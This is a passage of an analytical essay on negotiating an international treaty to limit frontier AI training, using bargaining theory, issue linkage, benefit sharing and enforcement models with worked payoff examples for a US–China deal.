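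Governments also tend to bargain longer over agreements they expect to last. Central banks that want to steady a currency for a few months usually agree quickly, while Russia and Japan have disputed the Kuril Islands for decades. Fearon offers such comparisons as suggestive, since he had no good way to measure how much governments discount the future. For AI, expected duration could speed up or delay an agreement. Governments have little reason to spend two years arguing about a compute limit if they expect new algorithms to make it obsolete in three, but they have strong reason to hold out for better terms if they expect it to fix the ranking of powers permanently.

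If states can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. States can still delay agreement when each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because holding out is a way to show that they can do without one. In Fearon's version with this uncertainty, the state that loses less from failure holds out longer and tends to get its way.

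Fearon finds this reasoning in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this brought. An American official confident of the country's lead in compute could argue the same today. But Matthew Evangelista, whose study Fearon draws on, concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any conceivable agreement with Moscow. If so, the two sides had no deal to bargain over.

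Deadlines help only if negotiators believe them. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to compromise on farm subsidies.

### The terms in dispute

Setting a limit on AI involves choosing a number and a way of counting. In the talks that led to the 1972 SALT I agreement on nuclear arms, the main obstacles included which missiles would count and at what relative levels. Negotiators on AI would have a similar argument about rented compute. A rule that counted chips by location would assign a cluster in Johor to Malaysia, while one that counted them by user might assign it to China. China would prefer the first rule if it had to stay under a national ceiling.

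China and the United States have taken opposing public positions on whether countries that are behind in AI should catch up. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence" and said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Neither speech was a negotiating offer, but Xi's argument supports a rule that lets countries that are behind keep developing AI, while Trump's position would be hard to reconcile with a common ceiling.

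Such a ceiling is of little use to a follower that cannot buy the chips to reach it. An export ban can therefore turn a ceiling into a near-freeze even if the treaty stays the same. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by an expert group whose two leaders work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, describes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less space for cooperation. The United States would also care about the chips it already has. If a freeze prohibited replacing old chips with faster ones, the United States, as the largest owner, would have the most to lose as its equipment aged. If the freeze allowed one-for-one replacement, computing power would still grow, and most of the growth would go to the United States.

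Members would also disagree over access to restricted models. One government may want to use a powerful model to find weaknesses in its hospitals and banks, while the model's home government fears that the other country will use it for attacks or copy it. Both could gain from a way to share only the defensive uses. Without one, they would have to weigh one country's protection against the other's risk. The dispute would extend beyond the United States and China. The Daily Jagran describes access to powerful models as a continuing problem for India, which prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform international rules.

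Inspection can set states against each other even if all of them want the treaty kept. The American envoy Averell Harriman assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, but Khrushchev refused to believe him and compared inspectors to a mouse that could not be kept from the cheese. As Fearon points out, satellites later allowed the two countries to monitor missile launchers without sending inspectors. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. Inspectors inside might learn about models, customers or military work, so each state has reason to want thorough inspection abroad and light inspection at home. The United States has most of the world's compute on its territory, so it would host most of the visits under a rule that treated every cluster alike.

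The distribution of economic gains is probably the least zero-sum of these questions, because wider use of AI can increase the total. Trump said in Shenzhen that American technology was producing prosperity "for people all around the globe". A low-income state could agree and still object that the profits and tax revenue went elsewhere. It would want a treaty to give it cheap access to AI or a share of the income, and a limit on training doesn't provide either.

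### If AI brings a lasting military advantage

The discussion so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own gains. Realists, who hold that states must guard their power because no world government protects them, doubt that governments think this way. They argue that a state may refuse a deal that would benefit it because its rival would gain more. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made the best-known version of this argument, against scholars who were more hopeful about international institutions.

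To see how much cooperation this fear would prevent, suppose each state in the example subtracts from its own gain a fraction k of its rival's gain. If k is one half, the original freeze is worth 1 − ½ × 4 = −1 to the follower, so the follower refuses it, and the leader refuses the ceiling for the same reason. But a compromise worth 2.5 to each is still worth 1.25 to each after the subtraction. More generally, a treaty that produced 5 units is now worth 5(1 − k) to the two states together, so it keeps half its value when k is one half and none when k is 1. Well before k reaches 1, the fear of relative gains rules out all but fairly even treaties.

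How large k should be depends on what a rival could do with its gains. Fearon argues that relative gains block cooperation only when states can neither promise not to exploit a future advantage nor divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of power. He found little sign that officials in the trade disputes Grieco studied feared such exploitation. They were bargaining hard for economic advantage, which is an ordinary distribution problem.

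Frontier AI fits the first condition better than trade did. If a lead in AI brought a lasting military advantage, the state that fell behind could not rely on retaliating later, because its retaliation would be too weak. China's mineral licences exclude American military users, which suggests that governments already think about gains in this way. It is less clear whether frontier AI meets the second condition. A freeze would preserve the present ratio of compute, so a leading state worried about relative gains would prefer it to a ceiling for security as well as profit. But better algorithms could still shift the military balance under a freeze, and nobody can predict in whose favour. Fearon allows that very risk-averse states facing that kind of uncertainty might prefer having no agreement to accepting any division.

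Duncan Snidal, who helped develop the rational design framework, found in a 1991 model that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among more than two. They could therefore still impede an AI agreement if the United States and China are the only states that matter at the frontier. Grieco also objected, in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

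A better reply is that states share some dangers. Experts writing for the World Internet Conference argue that AI risks cross borders and that no nation can remain unaffected. If an AI system escaped human control and harmed everyone, a government could hardly count its rival's losses as compensation for its own. Subtracting a rival's gains, which reduces the value of a chip deal, therefore does not apply to preventing such a disaster, however bitter the rivalry.

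Suppose that either rule would also remove a shared danger from which each state loses 5 units a year. Leaving relative gains aside, the freeze is now worth 9 to the leader and 6 to the follower, and the ceiling is worth 6 to the leader and 9 to the follower. Each still gains 3 units more from its preferred rule, but each now loses 6 units instead of 1 for a year of delay, and at a discount rate of 10 per cent the expected wait falls from 15 years to two and a half. The follower would even accept the harsher freeze, because its payoff has risen from −1 to 4, so a shared danger can lead to a very unequal treaty.

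This only works if both governments believe in the danger. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", but had bad elements that needed careful management. His government may be more worried in private than he sounded. The state that appears less afraid of failure can hold out for better terms, so a worried government has reason to sound calm.

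## How adding issues compensates the losers

A follower that would lose from a limit on AI training may still sign a treaty that imposes one if the treaty also gives it something worth more than the loss. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this idea from the economics of exchange. They pointed out that countries can link issues because each of them gains, and that this lets them reach agreements they would otherwise miss. Most of the well-publicized linkages of their day looked instead like exercises of power, in which a country used its dominance or veto in one field to win concessions in another.

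### Why differences make a trade possible

In Conjecture S1, Koremenos and colleagues propose that an agreement's scope widens as larger numbers of actors bring more varied interests. They reason that states in similar positions usually want much the same policy, so the obvious solution is for all of them to adopt the same national rule. These states may find the rule hard to carry out, but they don't need to add another issue. A larger group tends to be more varied, particularly in international politics, where the extra members are often poor countries joining rich ones. States that rank the issues differently can gain if each gives way on the issues it cares less about.

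Suppose a leader and a follower disagree about a compute limit and about the rules for exporting chips. Getting its own version of the limit is worth 4 units to the leader and 2 to the follower. Getting its own version of the export rules is worth 1 to the leader and 5 to the follower. A state that has to accept the other's version gets nothing on that issue. If they split the difference on both issues, the leader receives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and the follower 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. If the leader decides the limit and the follower decides the export rules, the leader receives 4 and the follower 5.

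The extra gain depends on the two states ranking the issues differently. Suppose the follower valued the limit at 8 and the export rules at 2. It would then care twice as much as the leader about each issue, but both states would put the limit first. The follower would refuse the swap, because it would get only 2 from it, compared with 5 from splitting the difference.

Under S1, extra members matter only if they bring new priorities. If Canada joined talks among the United States, Britain and Japan, the agenda might hardly change, but Kenya might care more about cheap access to AI than about any limit on training. In environmental treaties, rich countries that needed poorer ones to take part have often had to add development and technology to the agenda. Koremenos and colleagues do not claim that differing priorities make cooperation easier, since they can also cause the conflict.

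Conjecture S2 is that an agreement's scope widens as the distribution problem worsens. The reasoning starts with an issue that benefits mainly a few states while others lose. Adding a second issue with different winners lets the states that gain compensate the states that lose. The more each state cares about "its" issue, the more an agreement depends on linking the two. In both conjectures, the differences that cause conflict within one issue also let states gain by trading across issues.

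Legislators do something similar when they trade votes. Their trades can leave people worse off overall because a majority can bind a minority. Koremenos and colleagues don't expect that result in a new international institution, presumably because each state can decline to join.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) used various international cases to study what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. He found that adding an issue can create or enlarge a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy the zone.

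### A package in numbers

In the following example, a leader and a follower each expect a payoff of 0 if talks fail. A limit on AI capability protects the leader's position but reduces the follower's growth. Giving the follower access to the leader's compute and models increases the follower's growth but weakens the leader's position.

| Issue | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | +6 | −2 |
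| Access to compute and models | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +4 | +3 |

Both states gain from a deal that combines the limit with shared access. The follower would refuse the limit without access, and the leader would refuse to share access without the limit.

The totals show that a deal exists, but the states still have to agree how much access the follower gets. If the costs and benefits of access rise in proportion to the amount, the follower gains from anything above two-fifths of the full offer, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. The leader could afford almost three times the full offer, because 3 × 2 = 6. More generally, suppose the limit is worth G to the leader and costs the follower K, while full access costs the leader C and is worth B to the follower. A share s of the access leaves both ahead when

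K/B < s < G/C.

Choosing a point within that range creates a new distribution problem. Half the access would give the leader 5 units and the follower only 0.5, so the follower has reason to hold out for more. On Fearon's account of bargaining, the two governments could spend years arguing about the amount of compensation even though both want the package.

Now suppose the limit costs the follower 6 units instead of 2, perhaps because its companies were about to catch up.

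| Issue | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | +6 | −6 |
| Access to compute and models | −2 | +5 |
| These two together | +4 | −1 |
| Tariff relief | −1 | +2 |
| All three together | +3 | +1 |

The original package no longer works, because it leaves the follower worse off than it would be with no agreement. Adding lower tariffs on the follower's exports makes the package work again. A harder conflict has led the states to bring in a third issue, as S2 predicts.

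The limit in this second case is zero-sum. Koremenos and colleagues cite the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa, who argued in 1982 that wider scope can turn a zero-sum game with no possible agreement into a positive-sum one. The limit adds nothing to the two states' combined gain, which comes entirely from the other issues, 3 units from access and 1 from tariffs. If those issues were also zero-sum, the combined gain would be zero, and no combination of issues could leave both states better off.

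The leader could also close the gap without adding tariffs. If it could offer 50% more access, the package would give the leader 3 units and the follower 1.5. That is as good for the leader as the tariff deal and better for the follower. S2 is therefore most plausible when states have already traded all they are willing to on the original issues.

The leader could also compensate the follower with cash. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe transfers and issue linkage as probably the most popular strategies that scholars have proposed for building large coalitions. A cash payment only moves value from one state to the other, while adding a well-chosen issue also creates value. If the leader paid the follower 2 units, the leader would end up with 2 and the follower with 1. The leader would do better to offer tariff relief,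 which is worth 2 to the follower but costs the leader only 1.

### What a leader could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the main things that leading states could share. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the benefits of AI. Some people favour it for altruistic reasons, to help poorer countries grow or to give them more control over the technology they use. But leading states could also make access conditional on compliance with safety rules, which would make benefit sharing a side payment.

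The report describes three things a state can share. The first is the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through ordinary applications, interfaces that let other software use a model, or open models that anyone can download. The third is the proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from AI.

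An offer compensates the follower only if it provides more than the follower would get anyway. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI quickly by itself, and note that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1 were already available in most countries when they wrote. If the follower in the first example would get 4 of its 5 units of access from the market without a treaty, the promise adds only 1 unit. That is less than the 2 units the follower loses by accepting the limit, so it refuses.

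The country that leads in AI may also want to share it. Officials in the Trump administration have stressed the strategic value of spreading American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. Where that is the policy, Washington gives up little or nothing by selling AI to a third country. But the sale also gives it little bargaining power, because a government that expects American companies to arrive anyway has no reason to accept a training limit in return.

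Chips for China are the clearest case of an offer that would add something, because American export rules keep them scarce there. But this means the United States, as the leader, partly created the scarcity it would be offering to relieve. A package that relaxed the November 2026 rule on rented compute, for example, could leave Chinese companies better off than under the rule but worse off than before it. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of pressure as a drawback of benefit sharing, since powerful states could use access to push weaker ones into policies against their interests.

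### Can the leader deliver, and will it?

In the United States, companies own most of the chips and models, so the government can't give up access to them as freely as "the leader" does in the example. An export licence lets Nvidia sell to a foreign buyer but doesn't oblige it to, and Nvidia may have better-paying customers. An American president could promise cheap access to a model, but the company that built it might prefer to keep the computing capacity for its own products. To be sure of delivering, the government would have to buy the capacity or get a law passed. Dennis and colleagues cite the competing interests of key actors as a reason benefit sharing may prove unworkable.

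The follower's government faces a similar difficulty at home. A training limit would restrict its AI companies and perhaps its army, while tariff relief would help exporters of furniture or cars. The country as a whole might gain 1 unit, but those who lose may have more influence over the decision than those who benefit.

Timing can also cause an otherwise attractive package to fail. If the follower stops its large training runs first and the leader then withholds access, the leader ends up with 6 units instead of 4, and the follower with −2 instead of 3. A follower that foresees this will refuse to stop first.

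Exchanging in stages reduces the danger. If the two states divide the bargain into ten equal parts, the follower risks only 0.2 units on each. A leader that breaks its word on the first part saves 0.2 units but forfeits the nine remaining parts, each worth 0.4 units to it. It would forfeit nothing by defaulting on the last part, so an arrangement without a fixed end is safer. Staging also works only if the follower can resume training after the leader defaults. It probably could if it had kept its chips and engineers, although the lost months might matter a great deal in a fast-moving field.

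### When the compensation is dangerous

Sharing AI could harm the leader much more than lost sales would. Dennis and colleagues warn that it may spread systems with dangerous capabilities or intensify the competition that makes AI development less safe. If the leader thinks that shared chips will help a rival train prohibited models in secret, it might put its loss from granting access at 7 units instead of 2. The original package would then give the leader 6 − 7 = −1 and the follower 3, and the leader would refuse. Linkage can destroy a zone of possible agreement in this way, because the added issue removes the leader's reason to sign.

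A smaller offer might save the deal. If the leader offered 60 per cent of the access, it would get 6 − 4.2 = 1.8 and the follower would get −2 + 3 = 1. This assumes the danger shrinks in proportion to the offer, which may be wrong. Half as many chips might roughly halve a rival's capacity for secret training, but publishing a model for anyone to download is closer to all or nothing, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

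The forms of benefit sharing differ on all these points. The entries in the table are judgements and would change depending on the follower.

| Test | Chips and other resources | Access to models | Share of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the follower | High where export rules keep chips scarce, low where electricity is unreliable | High for restricted models, low for those already on sale | High for poor states, low for a rival near the frontier |
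| Who has to deliver | Chipmakers and cloud companies, with export licences | AI companies | Legislators for tax revenue, companies or their owners for profits |
| If the leader stops | Follower keeps the chips it has received | Follower loses the service at once, but keeps downloaded models | Follower keeps past payments |
| Danger to the leader | Follower may use the chips for prohibited training | Users may attack with a model or train a copy on its answers | Smaller, although money can pay for chips and staff |

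The third and fourth rows have opposite drawbacks. Once a follower has the chips in its own data centres, the leader cannot take them back if the follower cheats. The leader can cut off model access more easily, so a follower would hesitate to make its hospitals or tax offices depend on it.

One possible compromise is for the follower to rent chips in a third country. It would get the computation, while the leader would keep some power to end the arrangement. The American rule of November 2026 made such rentals harder, but the United States could offer to relax it for renters that accept inspection.

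Money seems the safest form of compensation, but it is also the hardest to value in advance. Some economists expect advanced AI to raise growth modestly, while others take much larger effects seriously. A share of future profits is therefore a gamble, and if states are as risk-averse as the rational design theory assumes, a follower will accept it only at a discount. A fixed annual sum would shift the risk from the follower to the leader.

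Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with low-risk, high-promise options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve development goals. These would be valuable to countries without reliable internet access, where a subscription to a powerful model is of limited use, but those are the states whose restraint matters least to the leader. They would mean little to China, whose restraint matters most, because it already has the infrastructure and wants advanced chips, the most dangerous form of compensation.

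This makes an issue outside AI, such as tariffs, more attractive to add to a deal between the United States and China than to one between the United States and Kenya. Tariff relief would not directly give a rival's army better models, but it would help the rival's economy, so a government worried about relative gains would still see some disadvantage in it.

### Who would need paying

Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, found that the direction of harm between states affects the scope of their agreements. When states harm one another in the same way, they tend to create narrow institutions based on reciprocity, in which each restrains itself because the others do. When the harm runs one way, as from an upstream country to a downstream one, they tend to widen the agreement by linking other issues to it. The downstream country has no pollution of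 its own to cut in exchange, so it has to offer or threaten something else.

In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) review a set of case studies and explain why threats can fail, using the hypothetical example of German industry dumping chemicals in the Ruhr and harming the Dutch downstream. A polluter knows that an agreement based on sanctions will end up punishing it and bring it few benefits, so it tries to block the agreement or stays out. A side payment gives it a reason to join. Mitchell and Keilbach found that states accept stricter and more specific rules in these exchanges because each side's benefit depends on the other carrying out the exact terms.

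Koremenos and colleagues count this study as strong support for S2, but grant that one case does not show how far the result extends. The mechanism also differs slightly from the conjecture's, because scope widened where the harm was one-sided. Two states that did each other severe and equal harm might disagree about a great deal and still settle it within one issue.

Whether the harm from frontier AI runs one way, as it does along a river, depends on the danger. If American and Chinese developers could each build a system that escaped control and threatened both countries, the harm would run both ways. Mitchell and Keilbach's finding would then suggest a narrow treaty in which each government limits training because the other does. Neither would need compensation unless the limit burdened one more than the other, as it does in the examples above.

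Other dangers fall more heavily on people outside the country where they arise. The owners of a data centre in Malaysia earn rent from foreign tenants, while most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm live elsewhere. Malaysia would probably want something in return for turning tenants away or admitting inspectors, such as secure supplies of chips for its remaining customers. Similarly, a company may win users by publishing a capable model, which criminals may then use against banks abroad. The company's home government bears the burden of restricting the model but receives only part of the benefit.

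On this logic, compensation goes to states that could do harm and would have to stop. A low-income state with no large data centres has nothing to give up, so other governments have little strategic reason to pay it. Taken strictly, the river analogy even implies that this state would have to pay every country with powerful AI for restraint, because it is downstream of them all, though it could hardly afford to. The altruistic case for benefit sharing gives such states priority, but the rational design theory predicts that they will receive less, whatever they deserve, unless the leader needs their votes, minerals or data-centre sites.

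Rewards create their own problems, including what Koremenos and colleagues call collective-action problems and perhaps adverse selection. Collective action fails when each victim waits for another to pay. Suppose restraint by one state would cost it 6 units and save each of five other states 2. The five together would gain 10, more than enough to cover the cost, but none would pay 6 alone to save 2. Adverse selection occurs when an offer attracts the wrong takers. If governments paid other states to give up frontier AI projects, a state with no serious project might announce one to collect the payment.

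### Conflict that stayed inside one industry

*Institutions for Flying* (Richards 2001) examines international aviation, a market in which states had plenty to fight over but did not bring in other issues. After the Second World War, governments negotiated bilateral agreements on which airports foreign airlines could enter and how much capacity they could offer, and let the airlines set fares together through the International Air Transport Association. These arrangements, named after talks between the United States and Britain in Bermuda, worked as a cartel for more than thirty years.

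To maintain the agreed fares, the airlines also had to agree on matters such as food and seat comfort, because an airline that couldn't undercut a rival's price could still offer passengers a better meal. The arrangements therefore covered every important form of competition. Some airlines also pooled revenue on shared routes, so an airline received part of the income from passengers who flew with its partner. According to Richards, these arrangements made it unnecessary to link aviation to other subjects.

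Koremenos and colleagues recorded the case as qualified evidence against S2 but admitted that one could read it either way. If aviation is a single issue, the states handled their conflict without widening the agreement. If routes, capacity, fares and meals are separate issues, the agreement was already wide.

In the harder case of the AI example, where the limit gives the leader 6 units and costs the follower 6, the two could similarly agree on a looser limit. If the looser limit gave the leader 4 and cost the follower 3, then combining it with the original access would leave each with 2 units, without tariff relief. The leader would prefer the three-issue deal, which gives it 3, and the follower would prefer the looser limit. A severe distribution problem can therefore lead to a wider agreement or a weaker rule, depending on which state gives way. Richards compares the choice among design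 features to a government's choice between fiscal and monetary policy, which can serve the same goal. Such substitutes make S2 hard to refute, because states with a narrow agreement may have dealt with the conflict in another way.

Companies could also evade an agreement to share AI revenue, as airlines did with their revenue pools. Airlines broke the rules by selling some tickets at a discount through middlemen, and the income from those tickets never entered the pools. An AI company that owed foreign governments part of its profits could likewise avoid paying by booking sales through a subsidiary or giving a model away with another product. The treaty would need to define AI revenue and give someone the right to audit it.

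The rational design project contained eight case studies, and only these two tested S2. Koremenos and colleagues call the support for it strong, which overstates the evidence, since one case was favourable and the other ambiguous. They also caution that finding conflict and wide scope together doesn't prove that conflict is enough to widen an agreement, since conflict may exist elsewhere without that result. None of the eight studies tested S1, which for now rests on the logic of exchange and on illustrations such as the environmental treaties that rich countries tied to development.

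## How one issue can enforce another

Compensation may persuade a state to sign an AI treaty, but it doesn't stop the state from breaking the treaty later. Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that an agreement's scope widens as the temptation to cheat grows (conjecture S3). They reason that a state will hesitate to break one promise if it would also lose the benefits of others. For example, the US government might give in to domestic pressure for tariffs on European wine unless it expected Europe to retaliate against American beef.

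According to Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, economists use the term "enforcement linkage" for punishing a violation on one issue with sanctions on another. This differs from bargaining over several issues at once. Koremenos and colleagues cite a formal model by Busch and Koremenos in which states are more likely to link issues when cooperation requires them to put more weight on the future.

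### When a state keeps its promise

In the simplest version of the repeated-cooperation model, an issue pays a state c units in every period of cooperation, or d units once and then nothing if it cheats. With a discount factor (the weight it puts on the next period) of δ, lasting cooperation is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c / (1 − δ).

The state complies if this is at least as much as d, so it needs

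δ ≥ 1 − c/d.

| Agreement | Cooperation, per period (c) | Cheating, once (d) | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limit alone | 2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Trade alone | 6 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Both, linked | 8 | 18 | 0.56 |

The last row adds the two issues together. A state that cheats under a linked agreement will cheat on both issues, since it expects punishment on both even if it cheats on only one.

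A state with a discount factor of 0.6 values the AI limit alone at 2/0.4 = 5 units, so it would rather cheat for 10. Cooperating on trade is worth 15 units to it and cheating only 8, and this surplus of 7 is enough to cover the 5-unit shortfall on AI. Under the linked agreement, the state gets 20 units from cooperating and 18 from cheating on both, so it keeps both promises.

The idea comes partly from research on cartels. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, found conditions under which competing in several of the same markets helps companies collude. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates their argument with two firms that can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor is at least 0.5. In a slower market, where each period lasts twice as long, they need 0.707. If a price cut in either market ends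 collusion in both, a discount factor of 0.618 is enough to keep prices high in both.

### Why the issues have to differ

Linking two identical issues does not help enforce either one, because it doubles both the penalty and the reward for cheating. Two AI limits with the payoffs above would together bring 4 units a period from cooperation and 20 from cheating, so the threshold would still be 0.8. Conconi describes this as Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result, which holds when the governments are alike and the issues are alike and independent of each other.

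Differences between the states can make linking issues useful. Suppose the leader is strongly tempted to break the AI limit, where it gets 2 units a period from cooperating and 10 from cheating, but less tempted to break the trade agreement, where it gets 6 and 8. The follower's payoffs on the two issues are swapped. At a discount factor of 0.6, both separate agreements fail, because the leader would break the AI limit and the follower would break the trade agreement. A linked agreement gives each state 8 units a period from cooperating and 18 from cheating, so both comply. Unequal compute could therefore widen an agreement's scope through enforcement as well as compensation, provided it tempts the two states to break different promises.

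Linking two issues works less well when cheating on one makes cheating on the other more rewarding. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that linking trade and environmental policy can strengthen cooperation on both when breaking the two promises together brings less than the sum of breaking each alone. With two identical AI limits, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 if cheating on both brought 16 units instead of 20, and rise to 0.83 if it brought 24. Chip sales may therefore be a poor issue to link with a compute limit, compared with one unconnected to AI training, such as furniture tariffs. A follower could stock up on imported chips and then use them to break the limit, so each violation would make the other more valuable.

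The 7 spare units in trade may not exist either. The example treats trade cooperation as all or nothing, but governments can set tariffs at any level. If they have already cut tariffs as far as the threat of a trade war can sustain, trade has no spare enforcement power. Limão finds that linking independent issues then strengthens one at the expense of the other, so a firmer AI limit would come with higher tariffs. He cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992) in which contact across two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

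### How much temptation a link can bear

At a discount factor of 0.6, the AI limit survives alone if a state gains no more than 5 units by cheating on it. Linking it to trade raises that maximum to 12. If cheating on the AI limit yields 40, perhaps because a secret training run would give a state a large military advantage, the linked agreements survive only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 8/48, or about 0.83. At 0.6, the state would get 20 units from cooperating and 48 from cheating, so it breaks both promises, and the trade agreement collapses even though it would have survived on its own.

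Governments that foresaw this would leave trade out of the treaty. In this example, S3 therefore holds only when the reward for cheating is moderate. The states have a reason to bring in trade when the reward is 10 units, but not when it is 4 or 40. To make the limit hold at 40, they would need linked issues with 35 units to spare, five times what trade provides.

Small changes can also break a link that works. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that linkage can sustain cooperation that would fail on each issue alone, but found it "often very brittle", because adding or removing an issue may destroy it. In the example, the link would break if the value of trade fell from 6 units a period to 5, because cooperation on both issues would then be worth 17.5 units, just below the 18 from cheating. If the United States and China come to depend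 less on each other's chips and minerals, the threat of losing that trade will do less to enforce a future AI treaty.

### Cheating that nobody detects

If a state trains a prohibited model in secret and nobody finds out, no linked issue can punish it. Suppose inspectors catch a secret violation with probability q in each period, and the cheater keeps its other benefits until they do. Cheating on the AI limit brings d − c extra units in the period, and if inspectors catch it, the state loses all future cooperation, worth C per period across all linked issues. It complies if

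q × δC / (1 − δ) ≥ d − c.

With the original payoffs, the extra gain is 8 units. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 has 12 units of future cooperation to lose, so inspectors must catch at least two-thirds of its violations. A more patient state, with a discount factor of 0.9, would keep an unlinked AI limit if inspectors caught 44 per cent of violations, and the linked agreement if they caught 11 per cent. Linkage can make up for weak inspection because a state loses more if it is caught, but it can't replace inspection altogether.

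It is uncertain whether inspectors would find a secret project. Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed checks would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but that advances in AI would weaken them. Inspectors would locate chips using supply-chain records, power consumption data, intelligence and whistleblower reports. They would also interview AI researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research.

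Other recent work shows that much remains untested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with limits on research, some aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that open research has shown that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected. That figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper says that active concealment needs more study.

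The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, a far smaller number. On ordinary assumptions about chip speed, even 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's upper limit, in about a month. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than outside researchers can, but nobody has shown this publicly. Declared data centres are easier to check because inspectors know where they are.

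Linking issues can also spread the damage from a false alarm. Thomas considers two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a bad result that the firms cannot distinguish from cheating. If the firms handle the markets separately, the chance that cooperation collapses in both is 1 in 16. If they stop cooperating in both whenever either has a bad result, the chance rises to 7 in 16. He also finds that linking a market where firms can see everything to one where they can't may not increase their profits. Trade and AI resemble that pair, because tariffs are public whereas training runs can be secret.

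### A lead that puts a state beyond punishment

A state might also cheat openly if it expected to become too powerful to punish. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race between two states or blocs, in which an agreement's stability depends on how much defecting first would improve a side's chance of winning. Verification alone may not protect an agreement, because a state could comply for years and then suddenly defect.

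In the linked example, even a small chance of escaping retaliation can make cheating worthwhile. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 20 units from complying and 18 from cheating on both issues. If it has a probability w of escaping retaliation and keeping the benefits of cooperation, its expected gain from cheating rises by 12w units. Cheating is then better than complying once w exceeds one-sixth, even without counting any prize for winning the race.

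Such a state has no reason to fear next year's tariffs, so adding more issues would not help. Koremenos and colleagues assume a long shadow of the future, meaning that states care a lot about later payoffs, and that assumption does not hold here. S3 is therefore least reliable for governments that take the most dramatic AI forecasts seriously, unless they also fear what they would be building.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such fear could make strong enforcement unnecessary. If political leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered everyone, no state with even limited trust that others were holding back would want to build it. In the example, if cheating on the AI limit exposed the cheater to dangers worth 6 units, the reward for cheating would fall from 10 to 4, and the discount factor needed to keep the limit would fall to 0.5. The state with a discount factor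 of 0.6 would then keep the limit without any link to trade. The argument depends on leaders agreeing about the danger, and a government that believed it could build superintelligence safely would still be tempted to do so.

### Threats that a government would carry out

Punishment has been automatic in the discussion so far, but in practice governments usually have to impose sanctions themselves and bear the costs. Koremenos and colleagues point out that an institution that relies on sanctions will last only if the members who are supposed to apply them have an incentive to do so.

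A threat to end trade permanently is hard to believe because both sides would want to resume it, but a temporary suspension can be enough to deter cheating. In the linked example, a state gains 10 units more from cheating than from complying in the first period. If its discount factor is 0.6, it then loses 9.4 units in present value if all cooperation stops for the next three periods, and 10.4 if it stops for four. A four-period suspension would therefore deter it, if the other states could bear their own losses for that long.

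The issues that a treaty might link to AI differ in what withdrawal would cost the punisher. The entries below are judgements.

| What the punisher withdraws | Cost to the punisher | Weakness of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | Higher prices for importers and consumers, though protected industries gain | Those industries may push for tariffs without a real violation |
| New chip sales | Lost revenue for chipmakers, and customers who turn to rivals | Empty if export rules already block the sales |
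| Mineral exports | Lost exports, and new mines abroad | Weaker if the buyer has stockpiles or other suppliers |
| Market access for companies | Fewer suppliers for domestic users | The other government can exclude companies in return |

For a threat to work, the punisher must have something to withdraw. The United States already blocks most advanced chip sales to China, so it can't threaten to stop them if China violates a treaty. It would first have to allow sales, which would also compensate China for signing, and then be ready to end them. China, by contrast, could punish the United States by restoring its suspended ban on mineral exports.

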